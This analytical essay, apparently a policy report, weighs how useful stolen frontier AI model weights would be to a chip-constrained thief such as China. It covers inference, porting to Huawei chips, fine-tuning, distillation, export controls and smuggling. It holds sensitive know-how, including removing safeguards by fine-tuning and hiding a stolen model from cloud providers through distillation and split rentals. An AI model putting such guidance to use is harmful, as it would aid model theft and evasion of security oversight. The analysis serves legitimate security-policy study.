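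DeepSeek provided stronger evidence on 1 December 2026, when it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic. Over two hours, the average request had about 98,000 input tokens. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second.

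凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) adds that 97.2% of the system's input was already in memory. At full load, each chip could process about 26,000 new input tokens a second. Because each request contained so little new text, a chip could start more than nine requests a second. DeepSeek calculated that each chip brought in about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at its off-peak prices.

So Chinese chips can serve long agent sessions quickly and at a commercial price. It is harder to estimate how many of them a stolen model would need. "Flash" usually means a developer's smaller, cheaper models, and a larger model would run more slowly on the same chips. DeepSeek also designed the model and had its own engineers tune the software for Huawei's hardware, while a thief's engineers would start with a model that somebody else had designed for different chips.

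### Moving a stolen model to other chips

A weights file consists of tables of numbers, which are usually named. An engineer can work out much of the architecture from the tables' names, sizes and order. But the file contains no numbers for some steps of the computation, such as the activation function, a simple formula that the network applies between its layers. One answer in a short forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, suggests trying the standard formulas one after another and keeping whichever scores best on benchmarks.

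In another answer, the writer guesses that the work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the model contains. That range is too wide to be very informative, but the writer gives a useful example. Engineers needed a fair amount of effort to get Google's open model Gemma working properly, even though they had a paper describing it and some faulty code to start from. The writer also thinks the thieves could probably steal important parts of the code along with the weights. According to a later comment, the architecture would then not be too hard to work out.

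LMSYS found that K3's unusual design broke most of the assumptions in its serving software. Three quarters of K3's layers overwrite their stored results at every token instead of adding to them, so the engineers had to rebuild how the software shares memory between requests. K3 also used a new activation function, and none of the existing code for the model's experts worked without changes.

Mistakes can also be hard to notice. An early version of LMSYS's code computed one quantity with a slightly different formula from the rest of the program. The answers looked correct while the stored results slowly drifted from their true values. The engineers had a reference to check against, but a thief with no working copy of the original might blame the model for their own coding errors.

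Even so, SGLang and vLLM could both run K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot had shared the architecture in advance and worked with both teams, and Nvidia had written some of the code. SemiAnalysis found K3 easier to set up than DeepSeek's V4 because the documentation was better. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a small company without special access also served the model that day, using the public download and the two free programs. A thief would have to adapt such software to the stolen model in secret.

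The first working version would also be slow. LMSYS's first version generated 44 tokens a second for a single user. Fifteen rounds of improvement raised that to about 113, partly by combining many small steps and reducing the time chips spent waiting for each other. The engineers then trained a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead so that K3 can check them all at once, which raised the speed to about 423. Someone who stopped at the first version would get about a tenth of the final speed from the same chips.

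Running a model on different hardware is harder because the fastest routines are specific to each kind of chip. Even moving a model between two generations of Nvidia chips can fail. The user who ran K3 on H200s found that most of the official instructions were for newer chips. vLLM's version had a memory fault while loading the weights, although SGLang worked. Moving a model from Google's or Amazon's own AI chips to Huawei's would require rewriting more of the code.

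Two developments have made this easier. DeepSeek has published Ascend code that covers low-level routines, communication between chips, memory and scheduling, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. AI models can also do much of the remaining work. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising low-level chip routines. Moonshot also tested K3 on such tasks, using both an H200 and another company's chip and allowing up to 24 hours, and found it competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5. A thief could use a free model to help get the stolen one running.

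A Chinese developer that already serves large models on Ascend chips could therefore probably get a stolen model running within weeks if it also had some of the code. If it had only the weights and the design was unfamiliar, it might need months. That delay would hurt the cyber team with 20 agents more than the shortage of chips, because free models would be catching up with the stolen one in the meantime.

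## What can be built on stolen weights with few chips

A thief can change a stolen model as well as run it, and many useful changes take far less compute than the original training run. The table gives rough compute requirements for a model with 100 billion active weights, close to the 104 billion that Kimi K3 uses for each token. The times are for 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a small cluster by the standards of leading companies.

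| Job | Operations | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 25 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning with a million attempts | 2.4 × 10²² | 29 hours |
| Distillation into a model a tenth of the size | 2.6 × 10²³ | 7.5 days |
| Further training on a trillion new tokens | 6 × 10²³ | 17 days |
| Reinforcement learning equal to 1% of a 10²⁶ run | 10²⁴ | 7 weeks |
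| Reinforcement learning equal to half of a 10²⁶ run | 5 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| A new model trained with 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 8 years |

These estimates assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, about 40% of its peak, and reaches 10% of its peak when generating text.

### Fine-tuning

Training on a token takes about six operations per active weight, against two for generating one, because the algorithm also has to work out how each weight contributed to the error, which costs about twice as much as making the prediction. This gives a common rule of thumb:

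training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens, the text of several thousand books, takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 170,000 times fewer than a training run of 10²⁶. Even 64 chips could finish in about six and a half hours.

Memory is more of an obstacle than arithmetic. In ordinary training, the chips hold every weight, a correction for each weight and running averages of past corrections, usually about 16 bytes per weight in total. For K3's 2.8 trillion weights, that comes to 45 terabytes, the memory of about 560 H100s. A thief with only 64 could leave the stolen weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones alongside them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting developers' know-how, counts such methods among those that can greatly improve a model without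 full retraining.

Fine-tuning is enough to remove safeguards or to teach a model an agency's own software and document formats. But the thief needs good examples of whatever the model is to learn, and for a difficult skill those may be harder to get than 64 chips.

### Reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, the thief needs tasks and a way to check the results, such as a program that tests whether an exploit runs, but no worked solutions. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The adjusted model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

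Generating these attempts takes most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. In its own tests, the share was 49% with ordinary production requests and 58% with longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model with answers capped at 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with caps of 32,000 or more.

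On the assumptions above, generation takes 57% of the time, even though it needs only two operations per weight and the update needs six, because the chips are much less efficient at generating. Waste can push the share higher. In the simplest set-up, every chip waits for the longest attempt to finish. In one widely used method, the attempts at a task are also wasted if they all succeed or all fail, because the method learns from differences in their results.

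*SortedRL* (2026) attributes the slow generation to memory bandwidth, which also limits how fast a model can be served to users. How much reinforcement learning a thief can do therefore depends largely on how fast its chips can serve the model. A thief with H20s, which have high bandwidth but low arithmetic speed, would be at less of a disadvantage here than in pre-training. The million attempts in the table, at 30,000 tokens each, would take 64 H100s nearly three weeks. The thief could also draw on a large public literature. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods for making this kind of training more efficient.

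How much reinforcement learning the thief would want is a separate question. By Ord's estimates, it added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, but by July 2025 xAI was using as much compute for it as for pre-training. On 1,000 chips, the smaller amount would take seven weeks and the larger seven years. Comparable figures for 2026 are hard to find, and McCandlish's total for most of that year's Claude models does not separate reinforcement learning from pre-training.

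A thief doesn't have to repeat the reinforcement learning the owner has already done. According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), developers typically discard the model's attempts at tasks after each round of updates, but what the model learned from them stays in the weights. The stolen weights therefore contain the results of an enormous amount of generation, but not the tasks or the programs that checked the answers. The thief would need its own tasks and checking programs to teach the model anything new.

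### Distillation with the weights in hand

If the stolen model is too large for the thief's chips, the thief can train a smaller model, usually called the student, to imitate it. People also train students to imitate models they reach through paid services, but they usually see only the text of each answer. A thief with the weights can also see the probability the model assigned to every possible next token.

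The student then learns by reducing this quantity at each position in the text:

loss = − Σ p × log q

Here p is the stolen model's probability for a token, q is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which might have 100,000 tokens. When the student trains on text alone, p is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for all the others.

Suppose the stolen model gives one token an 80% chance and another a 5% chance. The student would need about 475 text samples from the same starting point to learn the 5% figure to within about one percentage point. With the weights, one calculation gives the exact probability of every token.

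The thief can also feed existing documents to the stolen model, instead of having it generate text, and record its predictions at every position. The model processes these positions in parallel, as it does when reading a prompt, so a trillion tokens would take 1,000 H100s about six days, compared with about 23 days to generate that many. Training a student model with 10 billion active weights on the results would add less than two days. The thief would probably store only the few dozen most likely tokens at each position, because the full set of probabilities would fill about 200 petabytes.

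The thief can design the student for the chips it has. A student with 100 billion total weights, stored at 4 bits each, would take up 50 gigabytes, so it would fit on a single H20, while K3 needs at least 17 H20s. If the student used only standard layers, existing software for Huawei's chips could probably run it, and the thief would avoid much of the difficulty of moving an unfamiliar model to new hardware. The thief would still have to get the stolen model working properly somewhere, but only for long enough to train the student.

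The student needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, which weakens the argument that stolen weights are nearly useless for mass use because inference takes so much compute. If the whole saving carried over to serving, the national chat service that needed 44,000 GB300s with K3 would need about 4,400 with the student.

A smaller model distilled from the stolen one usually loses some of the original's ability. The loss tends to be greatest on the hardest tasks, which give a thief the most reason to steal. The smaller model also has to outperform free models that run on the same number of chips, or the thief gains nothing from making it.

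### Why the next model is harder

Any work built on stolen weights starts from a model that is getting older. Larger training runs and better algorithms together raise effective compute (compute adjusted for how well developers use it) about fifteenfold a year, based on figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that continues, the owner's newest model will have nearly four times the effective compute of the stolen one after six months, and fifteen times after a year.

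Training a stolen model on a trillion new tokens would take 1,000 H100s about 17 days and could teach it about recent events and software. But that is a small addition to the original training and wouldn't let the model catch up with a new generation.

To train a true successor, the thief would also need know-how that the weights lack. The weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but much less about how the developer cleaned the data, the order in which the model saw it, and how fast the training algorithm changed the weights.

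The RAND researchers distinguish between having one model and being able to build many. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Such knowledge is often easier to steal than weights, since a researcher can reveal an important idea in conversation.

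A training recipe is worth little to someone without the compute, data and engineers to follow it. A shortage of chips therefore reduces the value of a stolen recipe more directly than the value of stolen weights. A thief with few chips would probably prefer the weights, while one with plenty might want the recipe instead, or both.

A thief limited to 1,000 H100s would need eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, even with a perfect copy of the owner's methods, so it would have to steal again or fall behind. With 30,000 H100s, the run would take about three months, and the thief could use the stolen model while training its replacement.

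### When running the model is also a way to train it

Ord described a possible way round this problem, in which developers spend their extra inference compute on training. They might run a model with much more compute than usual and train the next version on the results. His argument that theft was losing value assumed that they would spend the extra compute on answering users instead.

One use of stolen weights is to produce training data. A developer can have a model write many proofs or programs, check them, and keep only the good ones. For work that is harder to check, such as essays, the model can edit several drafts and pick the best. It can also filter weaker documents out of human writing. Ord thought these methods might allow pre-training to grow again if a lack of good text was holding it back. A thief without the owner's data could make some this way, but would still need chips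 for a new pre-training run.

His more ambitious possibility is to repeat the cycle many times without starting from scratch each time. It is modeled on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead and find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's probabilities for each move directly. The better network improved the search, which then produced better training data for the network.

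After 36 hours, the program with search was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and millions of games against itself. Its rating with search was 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

A language model could go through a similar cycle by reasoning at length and then learning to give the same answers without the reasoning. Ord wasn't sure this would work. The gains might soon level off, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. It might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

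If it does work, it partly reverses his conclusion about theft. The owner would have done the long reasoning during training, and the finished weights would give good answers without it. Someone who stole AlphaGo Zero's final network would have had a professional-level player without running any of its training games, and could have run it with little compute. In the same way, the more inference a developer uses in training, the more compute a thief saves by taking the weights.

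Continuing the cycle is harder, because every round uses a great deal of inference. Suppose the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning and rejected attempts for each token worth keeping. Collecting a trillion good tokens would then require generating 100 trillion, which would take 1,000 H100s more than six years. A smaller collection in one field, such as finding software flaws, would be more realistic. The same chips could produce 10 billion good tokens in about three and a half weeks.

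### A stolen model as a researcher

A thief could also use the stolen model for AI research, as developers already do with their own models. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In the same figures, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

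Each copy of such a model could work as a researcher, so running more copies would provide more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers and costs as much to run as today's models, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of these experts. A thief with a tenth as many chips could still have hundreds of thousands, far more than the thousands of people leading developers employ. These AI researchers might then build a better model, which would do better research, and so on. Based on estimates that assume full automation and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

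The objection is that researchers need chips for their experiments too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers and compute for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks. A thief has to divide a small stock of chips among all three, so using more chips to run AI researchers leaves fewer to test their ideas.

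How much a shortage of chips would slow a thief's AI research depends on how large useful experiments have to be. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate is close to zero, so extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips. On that assumption, a thief with a tenth of the owner's chips for experiments could make at most about a tenth of the owner's progress, however many copies of the stolen model it ran.

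If small experiments reliably predict what will work at full size, the chip shortage matters much less. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other findings may not hold at larger scales. The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they may be a poor guide to research by hundreds of thousands of AI researchers.

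A good researcher can also get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight problems in AI development. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. For each problem, *TasteVal* compared the model with the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts working under the same limits.

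The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less experimental compute (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4). Since December 2025, this multiplier had doubled about every three months for the leading models. If the best free model follows the same trend three months behind, a thief would get twice as much from each hour of experiments with a stolen model as with the free one. For this purpose, stealing the model would help about as much as doubling the thief's chips. Because the growth rate is uncertain, the factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.4.

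That may be the best evidence that a chip shortage makes stolen weights more useful for research, but Jaffe and Sherburn measured time saved on one chip, running one experiment at a time. Their result doesn't capture the advantage of a larger cluster, which lets a laboratory run many experiments at once. Their problems also gave quick feedback and were small enough for a single H100. And the owner has the same model or a better one, so the theft leaves the thief better off than before but doesn't remove the owner's advantage in chips.

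Extra chips sometimes make no difference. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026) describes AI agents that carried out whole research projects and wrote papers about them. When OpenAI's Codex agent used eight H100s instead of weaker Nvidia A6000s, its average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to poor experiment design. If that is right, a thief with weak research agents would gain more from a better model than from better chips. Models have since become much better at choosing experiments, so chips may matter more now.

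### A scenario with a lagging thief

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes such a theft in detail. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models that speed up its own research. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, much of it from chips that are smuggled, old or about three years behind the best. Its leading developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain.

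China's leaders expect only one good chance to steal a model. They could take Agent-1, which would make their research nearly 50% faster, but they wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails. Russian spies obtain algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use because Russia has no large AI project.

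DeepCent then has trouble using its chips efficiently. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute, and DeepCent's chips are a mix of types that are lower quality on average and hard to connect and program. Within about a month, DeepCent's engineers and the stolen model, Agent-2, raise the chips' utilization to only slightly below American levels. That is optimistic, but the work is largely writing and testing code, which models already do well.

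By August 2027, DeepCent has also trained Agent-2 further. It is only two months behind OpenBrain but makes progress at about half the speed, mainly because it has fewer chips. AI multiplies the pace of its algorithmic research by 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain. DeepCent has lost its last spy and will have to train its own models from then on. The theft has helped it catch up, but the gap is now more likely to grow than shrink.

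Experiments are a greater problem for DeepCent than running AI researchers. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 AI researchers and 25% for their experiments. With half as much compute, DeepCent would need 12% of its own to run as many copies of a similar model and 50% to match the experiments. The remaining 38%, for training and everything else, would be little more than a quarter of the compute OpenBrain has left for the same purposes.

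These multipliers are forecasts, and they depend on China concentrating nearly all its AI compute in one project. If DeepCent had only a quarter of China's 12% share of the world's compute, it would have 3%, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, and the theft would help its research much less.

The forecasters have revised their expectations several times. In July 2025, they added a year and a half to their median date for AI that could do all of a leading company's coding. They later moved some dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

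In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario. They still thought 12% was a reasonable figure for China's share of compute, and a lag of about six months seemed basically right. But they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or made acquiring chips a high priority, so the most important condition for the thief's success in the scenario had not been met.

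They also corrected their forecasting model to account for the training needed to turn better methods into a better model. This lowered the estimated probability of very fast progress, even for the leading developers. The same training takes longer for a thief with fewer chips, so the thief would need more time to turn good ideas from a stolen model into a new one.

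## How short of chips the likely thieves are

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and its companies rent more abroad. That is plenty for an intelligence service with a stolen model, but too little to give most of the population an AI agent. Perhaps half of what Chinese companies use depends on smuggling, foreign data centres and American export licences, all of which Washington could try to cut off. Beijing's choices also cause part of the shortage.

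### Four years of controls

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making versions with slower connections, called the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped testing connection speed and relied mainly on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each number it handles. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limit, so Nvidia designed the H20.

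In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted separate sales of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, which Chinese chip designers had been buying from South Korea. In January 2025 it issued the diffusion rule, which covered model weights as well as chips, but it never enforced the rule. The same month it told foreign chip factories to check their customers more carefully.

The Trump administration then changed course several times. It halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 13 January 2026 it opened the way for exports of the H200. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. H200 sales to China could not exceed half the volume of equivalent sales to American users, and sellers had to certify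 that they were not materially delaying American orders. Each chip also had to pass through a test laboratory in the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

Export controls did not cover rented chips until November 2026, when a scandal broke over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. A new rule covering rentals took effect on 19 November, and Rhodium Group reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its trade blacklist four days later. Rental has not stopped yet, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

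### Has China bought the H200?

China had bought none of the newly permitted chips when Lohn testified in April 2026. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

The first sizeable deliveries of Nvidia H200s to China came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. A few other Chinese companies expected similar shipments, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.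 Most were permitted to go to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). On 17 November the acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s there (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*). Six days later the board brought back Jensen Huang (Occhino, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*). Huang still favours selling chips to China (ABC News, 2026, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*), so Kress's decision may not last.

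The 20,000 H200s that arrived in August are more useful for running a stolen model than for training a rival. Split into groups of 16, they could hold 1,250 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take all 20,000 chips nearly five months.

### Where the chips come from

Huawei, the largest domestic supplier, had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They rate a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. If a 910B is equivalent to a third of an H100, the total is about 900,000 H100 equivalents.

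Those sales overstate what Chinese factories can make. In October 2024 researchers found that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had made the main computing component of the 910B. The House Select Committee on the CCP says TSMC made nearly three million of these components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that passed them to Huawei. A 910B contains one and a 910C contains two, so the chips Huawei sold would have needed about 2.4 million. TSMC could have supplied all of them, though Huawei also has Chinese suppliers. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

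Memory also limits China's supply of AI chips. The committee says that ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's main memory maker, had not reached mass production of high-bandwidth memory, which left the country with virtually no domestic supply. Doubling processor output would help little without memory to package with the processors. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. They think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but probably not catch up.

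Chinese companies can also buy some weaker Nvidia chips, such as the L20 and L2, without a licence, but the committee describes those sales as relatively limited. Older purchases probably matter more, because China still has the A800s, H800s and H20s it bought legally.

Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using a front company to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips to China, in at least 21 shipments via Singapore and Malaysia. Such cases show how chips are smuggled, but not how many reach China in total. The opinion piece *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) says that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips are in Chinese hands, but gives no basis for the figure. At $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $10 billion would buy 250,000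 chips. Huang has denied that Nvidia sold restricted chips to China or that Megaspeed diverted any, though Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026) notes that this appeared to contradict what he had told House committees earlier that week.

Renting has been the easiest way to get the best chips. In October 2026 the Russian trade site ServerNews relayed an estimate that Chinese companies were using about a million H100 equivalents in foreign data centres, and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). The November rule has made that forecast doubtful. According to the House committee, ByteDance was reportedly deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Cottier and Bye rate a B200 at 2.5 H100s, so that deployment would equal about 90,000 H100s.

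| Source | H100 equivalents | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 900,000 | Sales up to March 2026 |
| Licensed H200s | 20,000 | Deliveries to two companies by August 2026 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 250,000–600,000 | An unsupported $10 billion figure; the range depends on chip type |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million | An estimate for 2026, before the November rule |

The rows leave out older legal imports and every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei, so they do not add up to a national total. They suggest that foreign chips matter at least as much as Huawei's. Rhodium Group's forecast for 2027 also supports this. It predicts that the American lead would double if Washington stopped rental, smuggling and H200 sales. If American compute stayed the same, this would mean that those channels supply about half of the compute Chinese companies use.

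In November 2026 Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at roughly seven times. Bogaart and colleagues' estimated shares, 72% against about 10%, give a similar ratio. But the measures differ, since Rhodium counts compute that Chinese companies can use anywhere, while a count of chips shipped to China would miss the ones they rent in Malaysia.

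### Which of these chips could run a stolen model

Chips inside China would suit a thief best, whoever made them. Nobody outside the country can easily see what a Huawei machine in Inner Mongolia is computing. Licensed H200s are nearly as safe for a thief, because although their licences restrict resale and unauthorised remote use, Tang and Tran doubt that American officials could verify how buyers in China use them. Owners of smuggled chips already hide them. Nvidia has software that can report which country a chip is in, but apparently only for its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Early versions of such checks were accurate to within a few hundred miles, and finding a chip does not reveal which model it is running.

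Renting chips abroad is riskier, because a thief would be putting a secret file on a machine that belongs to someone else, possibly an American company. Chinese models do run openly on American chips around the world. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) counts at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. They can offer it openly because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

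A cloud provider might not notice that a customer is running a stolen model. Providers measure each customer's usage for billing and can cut a customer off at once, but Tang and Tran explain that identifying what a customer is running requires closer monitoring, which raises privacy objections. From the outside, a stolen model with a trillion weights looks much like a freely available one. The thief is more likely to be caught once the owner discovers the theft, because investigators could then ask providers to look for matching files. Rounding the weights to fewer bits would defeat an exact comparison, but a more careful one would probably still find the match.

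The November rule itself would not stop a small operation. Morrison Foerster gives its threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, added up across a data centre or several linked ones. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the calculation is:

990 × 16 = 15,840 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

At the rental price assumed earlier, the attack on HAWK would have used about 670 chips for 60 hours, just under the limit. The team of 20 cyber agents would need far fewer chips. An agency with 5,000 agents would exceed the limit if it ran them all in one data centre, but it could divide the work among many small rentals. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted warned that if a sensitive job could run across ten clusters, regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower. But each rental puts another copy of the stolen weights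 where someone might find it.

A more careful thief could keep the stolen weights at home, distill them into a smaller model and run only the smaller model abroad, where it would look to the provider like any other Chinese model.

Rented chips help a thief even if the stolen weights never run on them, because each ordinary service that a Chinese company moves abroad can free chips at home. The November rule allows some of this by exempting commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online.

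### Putting scattered chips behind one model

Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's buildings in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, have about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, then used sales figures to work out which chips probably filled them. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Only two of the other Chinese sites Cottier and Bye examined seemed likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

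By August 2026, Horinger held about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold early enough to be installed. For inference, it matters little that the rest were elsewhere. If an older chip does a tenth of the work of a GB300, as guessed earlier, each round-the-clock agent needs about three chips, so Horinger's 910Cs could run some 35,000 agents.

Smaller projects would hardly affect other chip users. On the same guess, the agency with 5,000 agents would need less than 2% of the 910Cs sold. A national chat service that gave short answers would need nearly half of them, and one that used reasoning would need more than Huawei had sold.

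A government could disrupt other users less by using chips only when they are idle. If a service has enough chips for its busiest hour, and that hour has twice the average traffic, half of its capacity is idle on average. An agency looking for software flaws could use the quiet hours. Loading a model the size of K3 takes minutes once the file is stored near the chips, so switching between models each night would be practical.

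Differences between chips are a greater obstacle than the distance between buildings. According to the House committee, Chinese developers piece together compute from domestic and foreign chips, and the country's dozen or so chipmakers use incompatible software. Engineers would have to adapt the stolen model to each type of chip they used, so a government in a hurry would probably use only one common chip, such as the 910C.

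Taking a large share of the country's chips for months would hurt China much more. China already cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, as Bresnick points out, and Zhipu has had to turn customers away. If developers lost chips, their free models would probably improve more slowly, making it harder for Beijing to spread Chinese AI abroad. Beijing could still decide that a much better stolen model was worth the harm.

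### Scarce for training or scarce for use

Horinger is large enough for many frontier training runs but not for the biggest. If its chips reached the 40% of peak speed assumed for H100s, which may be generous for Ascends, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about five weeks. A run of 10²⁷, the size outsiders guess for Anthropic's largest models, would take about a year, while Colossus 2 could finish it in less than a month.

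The replacement effect is therefore strongest for the largest models. Chip controls alone would not stop a Chinese developer with good methods from matching a smaller model. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, however, would occupy one of China's largest sites for a year, and the resulting model might be out of date by then.

According to the House committee, Chinese companies have trained their most advanced models on rented American chips and used domestic chips largely for less demanding inference. The November rule mainly affects training. If it works, Chinese developers will find it harder to train a model that matches the frontier but will still have most of the chips they would use to run a stolen one, so the gain from theft could rise. Some companies would respond by moving training onto domestic chips, which would leave fewer for inference and limit that rise.

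Heim points out that inference depends more on memory than training does, which suggests that restrictions on memory limit the use of a stolen model at least as much as they limit the making of a rival. The restrictions also hurt training, because they reduce the total number of AI chips that Huawei can finish.

H200s suit both purposes. The House committee says China is steering less demanding work to domestic chips and using newly licensed H200s to keep its best models competitive. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". More H200s would therefore probably improve the thief's best alternative first and reduce the replacement effect.

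### Washington's limits and Beijing's choices

American rules alone keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China, but they do not explain why so few H200s arrived. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that the January 2026 policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make that year. The House committee mentions reports that more than 400,000 could reach leading Chinese companies after Beijing approved purchases. Known deliveries had reached about 20,000 by mid-August.

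Beijing caused much of this difference. Tang and Tran describe reports that it tied some approvals to purchases of domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio and warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. China had set out to reduce its dependence on foreign technology before the chip controls, in its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan. American conditions probably discouraged buyers too. The tariff raised the price, and Tang and Tran argue that demands for information about users can make a government more suspicious of foreign chips. Nvidia also needed time to make and deliver the chips.

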